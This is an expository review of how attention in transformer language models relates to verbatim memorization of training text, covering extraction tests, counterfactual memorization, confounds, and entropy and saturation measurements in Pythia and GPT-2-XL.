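# Attention patterns and memorization in transformer language models

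## Attention weights and memorized sequences

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text over a very large body of writing, and afterwards it can reproduce some of that writing word for word. This verbatim memorization raises privacy and copyright problems, since the reproduced text may contain a person's phone number or a page of a book. Nobody has fully explained how memorization happens inside the model. Researchers have looked for an explanation in attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Attention produces a table of numbers for every text the model processes, and researchers can compare the tables for memorized text with those for other text.

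*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) lists several passages that GPT-Neo 125M, a small public model, has memorized. One is a sign-up notice for a newsletter of the magazine *The Nation*. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of the notice, called the prefix (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The prefix includes a promise of "three actions in your inbox every week" and references to promotional offers and a privacy policy, then starts over with "Sign up for Take Action Now and get". The model finished this sentence the same way it ended the first time, then added a thank-you line, a pointer to the latest issue and a subscription offer. All 50 tokens it generated matched the true continuation, called the suffix.

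The start of this suffix already appears in the prefix, so the model could copy it from there. The thank-you line doesn't appear in the prefix, so its wording must come from what the model stored in training, perhaps from this exact notice or from many similar ones. An attention map, which lists how much each position in the text draws on each earlier position, could well show the copying. It is harder to say what the map would show for the thank-you line, because the map covers only positions in the text, and the line's wording isn't at any earlier position.

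### How an attention head works

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. To generate text, it picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. Nearly all current models use a transformer, a stack of layers in which each token position has its own vector (a long list of numbers). The vector starts as an encoding of the token alone and takes in context from layer to layer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate why context is needed with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" were replaced with "wide", "it" would mean the road, so the vector for "it" has to include information from the surrounding words.

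Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head has its own matrices, learned in training. At position *i*, with vector $x_i$, one head performs these steps:

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to obtain a query, $q_i$.
2. For every position *j* up to and including *i*, it multiplies $x_j$ by two other matrices to obtain a key, $k_j = x_j W_K$, and a value, $v_j = x_j W_V$. Later positions are out of reach.
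3. It computes a score for each *j*, the dot product of query and key divided by a constant: $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query. The division keeps the scores from growing too large.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1: $\alpha_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$.
5. The head adds up the values, each multiplied by its attention weight, and a last matrix $W_O$ converts the sum into the head's output.

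Suppose the model has reached the final "get" of the newsletter prefix and can attend to only three positions, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The scores and value lengths below are invented.

| Position | Score | $e^{score}$ | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "three" (earlier in the prefix) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Nation" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
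| "get" (the position itself) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.90 |

The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same row. If the score for "three" rose from 2 to 5, its weight would increase to about 0.98 and the other two weights would fall to nearly 0. Because every row adds up to 1, a head must put weight on some token even when no earlier token is useful.

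The last two columns show why a large weight doesn't necessarily have a large effect. "Get" has the smallest weight but contributes most to the sum because its value vector is ten times as long. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) criticizes analyses that rely on attention weights alone for this reason, and describes alternatives that account for the size of the value vectors.

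Attention weights are distinct from a model's learned weights, which are the entries of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and the other matrices and stay fixed once training ends. Attention weights exist only while the model processes a particular text, so an attention map cannot store a memorized passage. At most, the map is a trace of the model retrieving the passage.

Each row like the one above gives the weights for one position, and the rows for all positions make up the head's attention map. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall*, work with texts of 64 tokens, so each map is a 64-by-64 table with 2,080 weights, all on or below the diagonal. The largest model they study has 36 layers with 40 heads each, so a single 64-token text yields about three million attention weights. Some patterns are still visible. Dentan and colleagues point out vertical bars at line breaks, to which many later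 positions give weight, and slanting lines where a text approximately repeats itself. The second "Sign up for Take Action Now" in the newsletter notice should produce such a line, as should a repeated sentence in a text the model was not trained on.

### Feed-forward layers and the residual stream

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer, the other main component of each layer, processes every position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe an influential interpretation of this calculation as a memory. In this interpretation, each column of the first matrix detects a pattern in the input, and the matching row of the second matrix is the vector that the layer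 adds when the pattern is present. For example, a column could detect the end of a sign-up notice from *The Nation*, and the matching row could push the prediction towards "Thank".

Heads and feed-forward layers add their outputs to a position's vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. At the last layer, the model converts the sum into one score per token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can calculate each component's direct contribution to the logit of "Thank", apart from a rescaling step. A component can also act indirectly, by changing what later layers receive. For example, a head might bring the information "this is *The Nation*" to the current position, and a later feed-forward layer might use it to supply the word.

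Attention maps are hard to interpret because a head could show a striking pattern while the memorized wording is stored in another component. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) describe the evidence on where memorized text is stored as mixed, with some studies tracing it to feed-forward layers and others to attention heads. They doubt that memorized text depends on dedicated components and argue that it draws on the model's general language abilities.

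### The extraction test

Comparing attention maps first requires a set of passages that the model has memorized. The usual way to find them comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A suffix from the training data is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, given the *k* tokens that precede it there, produces it exactly under greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely next token). In the paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model produces it when given "My phone number is".

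In *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) surveyed the research and found no universally accepted definition of memorization, though the most common choice was a prefix and suffix of 50 tokens each. Fifty tokens are about 25 words in Carlini and colleagues' data. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) set both lengths at 32 tokens in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, and many later studies reuse their data. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested memorization at lengths of 16, 32 and 50 tokens.

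The share of memorized text that can be extracted depends heavily on the length of the prefix. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33 percent of their test sequences from a model with 6 billion parameters when they gave it 50 tokens of context, and 65 percent when they gave it 450. They had deliberately filled the test set with repeated text, so neither figure is a general rate. A sequence that the model fails to reproduce from 50 tokens may still be memorized and appear with a longer prompt. Any comparison group of "non-memorized" text probably contains some of these sequences.

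Exact match is also a strict test. When Stoehr and colleagues replaced one token in the newsletter prefix, the model opened with "03 in your inbox every week" and then returned to the memorized thank-you line and subscription offer. They score a continuation by the number of correct tokens before the first mistake, so this one scores zero. How a study classifies near misses affects which passages it compares. Of 13,450 passages, Stoehr and colleagues classed the 442 with all 50 tokens correct as memorized and the 12,422 with at most 10 correct as non-memorized, and left out the 586 in between. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro count every inexact continuation as non-memorized, even one with a single wrong token. This makes their two groups more similar, which would tend to make a difference in attention look smaller than it is.

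According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), researchers widely accept that memorization is the simplest explanation when a model reproduces known training text under greedy decoding. This test reveals less about how strongly the model memorized the passage, because greedy decoding takes the top token whether its probability is 99 percent or 1 percent. If every token in a 50-token suffix were the top choice, but the first had probability 0.99 and the others only 0.01 each, greedy decoding would still produce the suffix, even though the model would assign the whole string a probability of about $10^{-98}$. Some text, such as a run of consecutive numbers, also passes the test because it is easy to continue, and distinguishing such cases from memorization is a separate problem.

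### Why the same models keep appearing

The extraction test requires the training text, and most developers do not publish theirs. *The Pile* (2021) introduced the main exception in this literature, a public collection of 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources. The research group EleutherAI trained two families of models on it. GPT-Neo, an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, comes in four sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released sixteen models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with each size trained once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. The order of the training data is known and is the same across sizes, and the group published 154 snapshots of each model from different points in training. Researchers can therefore check what a model had been trained on when it first reproduced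 a passage.

In Pythia, but not in the other family, the attention heads and the feed-forward layer at a given depth process the same vector in parallel, so only later feed-forward layers can use the heads' output.

Researchers also choose Pythia partly for convenience, because a public list of its memorized sequences already exists. Carlini and colleagues estimated that running the largest GPT-Neo model over the whole Pile would take more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they tested samples of about 50,000 sequences. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), Dentan and colleagues, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro all use the Pythia list. It contains every sequence that passed the 32-token test, but its makers tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence, about 3 percent of the text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization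 in Language Models* (2026) still uses Pythia, following memorized sequences through the models' training.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also include GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model. They searched OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the model's training set, WebText, which OpenAI never released. A match in OpenWebText is slightly weaker evidence of memorization, since nobody can confirm that the passage was in WebText.

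All these models are small and old by current standards, and none was trained as a chat assistant. Stoehr and colleagues warn that assistants may memorize quite differently. What a model memorizes also depends on its size. In the Pythia family, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues found that the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized about 95 percent of the sequences that the 160-million-parameter model had, but these made up only 29 percent of the larger model's total. A study of a model as small as GPT-Neo 125M therefore probably concerns passages that almost any larger model would memorize, and it may miss whatever is distinctive about the passages that only larger models memorize.

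### Three claims about attention

When somebody reports an attention "signature" of memorization, the word can cover three claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that attention differs on memorized text, which comparing attention maps is enough to establish. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report that attention heads in Pythia-2.8B and GPT-2-XL concentrated their weights more sharply on memorized sequences than on others. Such a difference could help detect memorized text even if nobody knew what caused it.

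The difference in attention does not by itself show that memorization causes it. The newsletter notice, for example, is repetitive and made up of stock phrases, and the model is very confident of each next token. Any of these could shape an attention map even if the model had not stored the passage. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's two groups of sequences also differ in confidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the average gap between the logits of the most likely and second most likely tokens was 8.79 on memorized sequences and 2.01 on the others, so the contrast in attention might reflect confidence or easy text. They call their account correlational and leave a comparison with equally predictable non-memorized sequences to future work.

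Huang and colleagues isolate the cause another way. They continue training a Pythia model twice from the same snapshot, on the same data, but in one run they insert new passages at a chosen frequency. Both models can then process the same passage, which only one of them has trained on. Since the passage's repetition and stock phrasing are the same for both models, any difference between them is mostly the effect of training on it.

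Attention must take part in recalling a memorized sequence, because no other component moves information from the prefix to the position where the model produces the next token. Dentan and colleagues reason similarly that an exact continuation requires causal links between prefix and suffix, so they look for those links in the attention weights. But the model uses attention this way for all text, so the claim that attention carries out the recall is interesting only if certain heads do something for memorized passages that they do not do for ordinary text. Attention maps alone cannot show this, because a feed-forward layer may be supplying the words. Researchers have to intervene in the model. They can switch heads off (ablation) or copy internal values from a run on one text into a run on another (activation patching), and then check whether the model still produces the memorized passage.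 They also have to check the model's other output, since losing the passage would mean little if the model had also lost its ordinary English.

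## Telling recall from prediction

A model reciting a poem predicts one token at a time, as it does with any other text, so recall differs from ordinary prediction in why the prediction is correct. A model trained on almost any body of English text would learn to continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" with "Thursday". But it would learn to continue "My phone number is" with a particular person's number only if that number was in its training data, so producing the number is recall.

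The extraction test cannot distinguish recall from prediction, because it is run only on the finished model. To tell them apart, researchers have to know what the model would have produced if it had not been trained on the sequence.

### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure this by comparing models that trained on a document with models that did not. For a document $x$ in a dataset $D$, the score is

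$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of $D$, $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$, and $M$ is the model's performance on $x$, measured as the share of tokens in $x$ that it predicts correctly given the true preceding tokens. The first term averages over subsets that contain $x$ and the second over subsets that do not. If models with the document in their training data average 0.95 and models without it average 0.30, the document scores 0.65.

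Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models were therefore trained on any given document and the other 300 were not, and they used the same 400 models to score every document. Comparing just two models would not work well, because training is random enough to hide the effect of one document.

In a collection of news articles, a report written in all capital letters scored 0.65. A story about a Texas student's suspension from school scored 0.28, and templated notices about stock options that differed only in the company and figures scored about 0.04. The most irregular texts also scored low, because even models trained on them did not learn them.

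### Four cases under both definitions

The extraction test and the counterfactual score give conflicting results for a good deal of text. The table gives the expected results for four kinds of sequence in a large training set. Its last column shows a variant of the counterfactual score in which researchers remove every copy of the sequence from the training data, whereas Zhang and colleagues remove one document at a time.

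| Sequence | Extraction test | Score, one document removed | Score, every copy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from 1 to 1,000 | Passes | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| A common software license | Passes | Near 0 | Fairly high |
| A random string, repeated in many documents | Passes, with enough copies | Low | Close to the maximum |
| Opening lines of a famous sonnet | Passes | Near 0 | High |

A model can count through a run of numbers it never saw in training. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* to argue that tests that check only whether a model reproduces a sequence misclassify learning as memorization.

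The license also scores near zero when one document is removed, but here it is because thousands of other copies remain and the model learns the wording from them. Zhang and colleagues intended the score to filter out common text and find documents with rare information. Among articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation -0.39). Yet a model could not produce the exact wording of a license from knowledge of English alone. A model that reproduces it is recalling it, with some help from clauses that many licenses share.

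Copies of the random string in other documents can greatly lower its score. Suppose ten documents contain the string and each has an independent one-in-four chance of entering a model's training data. Of the models that lack one particular document, only $0.75^9$, or about 7.5 percent, also lack the other nine. The rest have trained on the string at least once, which narrows the gap between the two averages. If researchers removed all ten documents together, the models without them could predict the string only by chance, and the score would be close to the accuracy of the models that had learned it.

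"Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" is shorter than the usual 50-token suffix, so the extraction test would have to cover several lines of the sonnet. As with the license, a model trained without any copy would be very unlikely to produce those lines, even though meter and rhyme narrow the choice of words a little. Only removing every copy from the training data distinguishes the sonnet from the counting sequence, because the extraction test and the removal of one document each give the same result for both.

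In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected about 152,000 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half it reproduced exactly when given the first. They then deleted these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. When they deleted only exact 50-token matches, the new model still completed up to 40 percent of the sequences. When they deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, it completed about 1 percent.

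With the weak filter, the surviving sequences included famous quotations, which the model could learn from slightly different copies elsewhere in the data. With the strict filter, more of them were patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a model of similar size from the open OLMo-2 family. It completed 74.4 percent of the test sequences without having trained on exact copies. "Every copy" of a sequence is therefore hard to define. A filter that misses near-duplicates makes recall look like prediction, while a very strict filter also removes phrases that are common in the language generally.

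The two definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose training on a document raises a model's accuracy on it from 30 to 90 percent. The document scores 0.60, near the top of the range Zhang and colleagues observed. But if errors were independent, the chance of 50 correct tokens in a row would be $0.9^{50}$, or about half a percent. The document would almost certainly fail the extraction test and could end up in the "non-memorized" group of an attention study, even though training on it had greatly changed the model's predictions.

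Ghosh and colleagues found that the choice of definition can reverse the order in which a model appears to memorize strings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial grammar and tracked three that differed in frequency. With a fixed threshold for prediction error, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. With the counterfactual measure, it memorized the rarest first. A frequent string follows rules that many other strings share, so a model can predict it fairly well without training on it, and the advantage from direct training takes longer to appear.

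They also propose a stricter measure, contextual memorization, under which a string counts as memorized only once the model's error on it falls below the lowest error that a model trained without the string ever reaches on it. Any improvement up to that level could have come from learning the language.

### What memorized sets contain

Attention studies usually select their memorized sequences with the extraction test, so licenses and counting sequences can end up in the same group as private phone numbers. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, examined the make-up of such groups, as well as switching off individual attention heads. They used 20 models from six families, with prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens. They classed text as structural if it follows a strict grammar, as code and mathematical expressions do, and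 as semi-structural if it has a set style, as legal documents do. The rest was free text. These are the shares of memorized sequences for the largest model they report in each family:

| Model | Structural | Semi-structural | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 74.3% | 17.1% | 8.6% |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 58.7% | 13.2% | 28.1% |
| OLMo1 7B | 49.7% | 34.6% | 15.7% |
| OLMo3 32B | 44.4% | 7.9% | 47.7% |
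| OLMo2 32B | 39.8% | 12.1% | 48.1% |

The structural share was about 75 percent in all three Pythia models reported, compared with 40 to 49 percent in the OLMo2 and OLMo3 models. The table does not include StarCoder, a family of models trained only on code.

Chen and colleagues drew 300,000 sequences from each domain (a source or type of text), regardless of its size in the training data, so these figures don't describe everything the models memorized. They also counted a mixed domain in OLMo2's data entirely as free text, which probably accounts for part of the gap between Pythia and OLMo2. Even so, code and similar text clearly dominate what Pythia memorizes, and most research on attention and memorization uses Pythia. An average over its memorized sequences therefore mainly reflects structural text. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* and Dentan and colleagues divide memorized sequences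 into kinds instead of taking a single average.

### Why ordinary text is a poor comparison

If the memorized and comparison sets contain different mixes of text, attention can differ between them even when memorization has no effect. As an invented example, suppose a head gives its most-attended position an average weight of 0.6 on code and 0.4 on prose, whether or not the model has memorized the text. If the memorized set is 75 percent code and the comparison set is 20 percent code, with the rest prose, the averages are 0.55 and 0.44. The gap of 0.11 comes entirely from the different mixes of code and prose.

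Separating code from prose would remove this problem but leave others. Memorized passages may repeat themselves more than other passages of the same type, which would give a head that finds earlier occurrences of a phrase more to attend to. Chen and colleagues found that token frequency also differs, with non-memorized sequences more often consisting of rare tokens, although the two groups overlap.

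Predictability is harder to control for because it is partly a result of memorization. A model is confident about the next number in a sequence because the pattern is easy, and about the next word of a sonnet because it was trained on many copies of the poem. If heads concentrate their attention whenever the next token is nearly certain, both texts will show more concentrated attention than ordinary prose.

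### A matched control

The missing comparison is between memorized text and equally predictable text that was not in the training data. Researchers would match each memorized sequence with a new text of the same type that has a similar amount of internal repetition and that the model predicts with the same confidence. If attention still differed, none of these properties could explain the difference.

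Researchers must first make sure the comparison text is new to the model. The near-duplicates that Liu and colleagues found show that searching for exact matches is not enough. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) take a safer approach in *FictionalQA*. They had a language model write news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, then trained several models on some of the documents and held back the rest. Before this training, the models almost never produced the last 50 tokens of a document exactly. Afterwards they did so for many of the documents they had trained on, but still almost never for the others, even though these described the same events in the same styles. Exact completion in this setting is therefore good evidence of recall.

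Matching predictability is harder. Ghosh and colleagues pair each training string with an unseen string of equal frequency in their artificial grammar, so they don't have to retrain a model for every string. They acknowledge that two such strings may still differ in difficulty. For natural text, Liu and colleagues check whether a model trained on separate data completes the same sequence, which would suggest that the sequence follows a general pattern. This check works poorly for famous text because a well-known sonnet, for example, is probably in both training sets.

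New prose that matches memorized prose in both text type and model confidence may hardly exist. The held-back documents in *FictionalQA* closely match the training documents in style and subject, but the models were not confident enough to complete them. New text that a model predicts with near certainty for 50 tokens is mostly counting, lists and boilerplate, so matching for confidence brings back the difference in text type. Researchers could instead match single tokens, comparing attention at almost certain tokens in new prose, such as "America" after "the United States of", with attention at equally certain tokens in memorized prose.

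Huang and colleagues' paired models keep text type and repetition constant, but the model trained on a passage will also be more confident about it. A confidence-matched comparison is therefore still needed to show that a change in attention involves more than confidence.

### Memorizing as pattern recognition

All of these comparisons assume that memorized text and text predicted from patterns are different enough to separate. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, give a reason to doubt this. They trained models for several passes over mixed datasets and tracked which sequences the models had memorized at each stage. The models memorized different parts of the data in distinct bursts and in a consistent order. If they had simply stored sequences one by one, the number memorized would have grown steadily, or the models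 would have remembered whatever they had trained on most recently. Panwar and colleagues attribute the bursts and their order to each part of the data having its own underlying patterns.

Easily learned patterns also helped the models with new text, but more complex patterns did not. A model may therefore memorize a sequence through the same kind of learning that produces general knowledge, except that the pattern it finds is useful only for the training data. In datasets with weak patterns or none, larger models sometimes memorized later than smaller ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that memorization is merely storage, since larger models have more room to store sequences.

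A model can use a pattern to memorize even a random string. Álvarez Lucendo's master's thesis, *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), describes a setting in which models memorized random token sequences faster than natural language. He argues that memorization speed depends on how easily the model can identify a sequence from its prefix. A single distinctive token at a fixed position makes this easy, and the model can then learn a rule that links the token to one continuation. His experiments with artificial data support the idea, but similar changes to natural text had no detectable effect.

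Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained small transformers on artificial versions of two tasks, arithmetic and factual recall. The smallest models extended the arithmetic to new cases but failed to memorize the facts, while larger ones memorized the facts but failed at the new arithmetic. This shows that a model can have one ability without the other, at least when it is very small, though current language models plainly do both.

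The counterfactual definition still works if recall and prediction use the same mechanism, because it depends only on how the model's output changes when the sequence is missing from training. But its scores are continuous, and the definition sets no threshold for recall. Researchers studying attention could therefore plot it against the score instead of splitting sequences into two groups. A gradual change in attention would fit the view that recall draws on ordinary pattern learning, while a sudden change would be a reason to look for a separate mechanism.

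## How concentrated attention is on memorized text

Before researchers can plot attention against a memorization score, they need a number that summarizes a row of attention weights. One such number is attention entropy, which measures how widely a position spreads its attention. For position *i*, with attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, it is

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy is 0 when one position receives all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ positions receive equal weight. In the newsletter example, the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three positions. Increasing the score for "three" to 5, as before, would lower the entropy to 0.13. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the number of equally weighted positions that would be just as spread out, which is easier to interpret. For the original row, this number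 is $e^{0.83}$, or about 2.3.

The maximum possible attention entropy grows with the length of the text, from 2.08 at the eighth token to 4.16 at the 64th, so raw entropies are comparable only between texts of similar length. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025), which relates attention to human reading, corrects for this by dividing each entropy by the maximum for the number of preceding tokens.

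Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro average the raw entropy over positions and sequences for each head. They also measure saturation, where a position puts nearly all its attention on one position, by counting the rows whose largest weight exceeds 0.95. Finally, they measure cross-head agreement by counting how often rows from different heads have their largest weight on the same position. For example, three heads would agree at the final "get" of the newsletter prefix if they all had their largest weight on "three".

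### The theory behind saturation

The idea that saturation indicates retrieval comes from work on associative memories, systems that return a stored item when given a similar cue. The classic model is the Hopfield network of 1982. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) introduces a version whose retrieval step uses the same formula as attention. The query is the cue, the keys are the stored patterns, and softmax determines how much each pattern contributes to the result.

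If one pattern matches the cue much better than the others, the network returns that pattern almost exactly, and the error shrinks exponentially as the gap between its match and the others grows. If several similar patterns match, the result is close to their average, and if no pattern stands out, it is close to the average of all the patterns. On this account, an attention row retrieves a single pattern when it is saturated and blends patterns when its entropy is high.

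The patterns in this memory are the tokens of the current text. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes attention as a short-term memory of the context and the feed-forward layer as a long-term memory. A saturated head could retrieve "three" from the newsletter prefix, but not "Thank". An attention head's learned matrices can also act as an associative memory, as in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), but an attention map doesn't show these matrices.

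Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, asked how many training examples a single attention layer can fit exactly. Each of their examples has a context of $n$ token vectors, a query vector and a label that the layer must output. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions on the data, a layer with $H$ heads can fit at least

$$H(r-1) + 1$$

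examples, where $r$ is the smaller of $n$ and the query length $d_h$. With 8 heads and $r = 32$, this guarantees 249 examples. Capacity therefore grows in proportion to the number of heads.

The proof chooses query and key matrices that make the heads' combined outputs for different examples linearly independent, meaning that no example's output is a weighted sum of the others. It then solves a system of linear equations for the remaining matrices so that the model maps every example to its label. These remaining matrices store the labels, while the attention weights only make the examples distinguishable.

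The first step of the proof uses saturation. It adds heads one at a time and gives each new head $r-1$ examples of its own to memorize. Adjusting the new head would normally also change its output on the examples that earlier heads memorize. To prevent this, the proof adds a very large term to the new head's scores on those earlier examples only. The new head then saturates on them, putting nearly all its attention weight on one token, so further adjustments barely change its output there.

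Mahdavi and colleagues found a similar division in trained models. They trained a layer with 8 heads until it had memorized about 1,300 artificial examples, and counted a head as saturated on an example if one of its attention weights exceeded 0.99. Most heads were saturated on most examples, but almost every example had at least one unsaturated head.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro cite Mahdavi and colleagues' theory for the claim that memorization capacity arises from saturation, because a saturated head can retrieve a token precisely. That is the associative-memory account, but Mahdavi and colleagues state in a footnote that they define memorization differently. Saturation has almost the opposite role in their proof, where it keeps a head from interfering with examples it isn't memorizing.

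*Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2024), the other theoretical work that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro cite, improved the guarantee to $Hd_h + d$ associations for a context of any length. An association pairs a token sequence with the one token that should follow it, and $d$ is the length of a position's vector. A single layer with GPT-2-XL's dimensions ($H = 25$ heads, $d_h = 64$ and $d = 1{,}600$) could store at least 3,200 associations. The proof saturates the attention by letting some scores grow without limit, but this is only a mathematical device and doesn't imply that trained heads saturate when a model recalls something. Dana and colleagues also concluded that, difficulties of training aside, attention heads generally memorize less than feed-forward layers.

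Complete saturation can prevent memorization. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer with one layer and one head can memorize sequences with softmax but not with hardmax. Hardmax puts all the weight on the highest score, so every row is fully saturated.

These capacity results all concern very small models, and some cover attention without the feed-forward layers. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that the theory motivates their hypothesis about saturation but does not directly apply to the models they study.

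### Measurements in Pythia-2.8B and GPT-2-XL

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's main experiment removes attention heads, but they first measured the intact models:

| Measure | Pythia-2.8B, memorized | Pythia-2.8B, other | GPT-2-XL, memorized | GPT-2-XL, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy per head | 2.08 | 2.21 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Saturated rows, all heads (millions) | 22.9 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 23.0 |
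| Gap between top two logits | 8.79 | 2.01 | 7.68 | 2.02 |

Attention entropy was about 6 percent lower on memorized text than on non-memorized text in Pythia-2.8B, and about 2 percent lower in GPT-2-XL. These entropies are equivalent to spreading attention evenly over roughly 8.0 positions on memorized text and 9.1 on non-memorized text in Pythia, and over 3.6 and 3.7 positions in GPT-2-XL. Saturated attention rows were 1.40 times as frequent on memorized text in Pythia and 1.76 times as frequent in GPT-2-XL.

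GPT-2-XL thus had the larger difference in saturation but the smaller difference in entropy. This is possible because the saturation count depends on a threshold, so a row whose largest weight rises from 0.94 to 0.96 adds one to the count even though its entropy hardly changes. Saturated rows may also be too rare to move the average entropy much. If the Pythia counts cover all 20,000 sequences in each group, a head had about 1.1 saturated rows per memorized sequence and 0.8 per other sequence, so nearly all its rows were unsaturated in both groups.

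Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report these averages without the variation between heads or sequences, so the 6 percent could come from a slight shift in most heads or a large shift in a few. It is also hard to tell how often a single memorized passage would stand out from other text.

Cross-head agreement among saturated heads was also markedly higher on memorized text, which Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro interpret as heads converging on the same evidence. But the number of agreements tends to rise with the number of saturated heads. Ten saturated heads form 45 pairs that could agree, while fourteen form 91, about twice as many. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro raise a similar concern about their comparison of agreement before and after removing heads, but it applies equally to the comparison between memorized and other text.

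### Confidence as an alternative explanation

The difference in confidence is much larger than any of the differences in attention. A gap of 8.79 between the top two logits makes the top token about 6,600 times as probable as the second, while a gap of 2.01 makes it about 7.5 times as probable. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not control for the difference in confidence.

*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier found the same difference in confidence by measuring output entropy, which is calculated from next-token probabilities instead of attention weights. Output entropy was lower on memorized sequences than on others, and it dropped around the 32nd token on memorized and half-memorized sequences.

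However, confidence and concentrated attention don't always go together. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions from a test of truthfulness. Between the first and last fifth of the answers, attention entropy rose in all four models, meaning their attention became more diffuse. Output entropy fell in two of them, meaning they became more confident, and rose in the other two.

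This evidence is weaker than it appears because Adeseye and colleagues did not correct for answer length. Attention entropy tends to rise as an answer gets longer, since each position has more tokens to spread its weight over. Their result still shows that researchers can't assume a more confident model has more concentrated attention. The matched control described earlier would directly test whether predictability explains the gap.

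### Attention sinks

All three attention measures can also reflect attention sinks, which are positions, often the first token, that receive a lot of attention largely regardless of the text's content. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token frequently receives the largest weight in 98 percent of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

An attention head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful, and the first token is a convenient place. Every later position can attend to it, and its vector never takes in information from the rest of the text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) suggests that weight on the first token slows the mixing of information between positions and may keep it from going too far.

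*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studied the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and is related to GPT-2-XL. The study used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from ordinary language, math problems and code. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average attention weight of 0.56.

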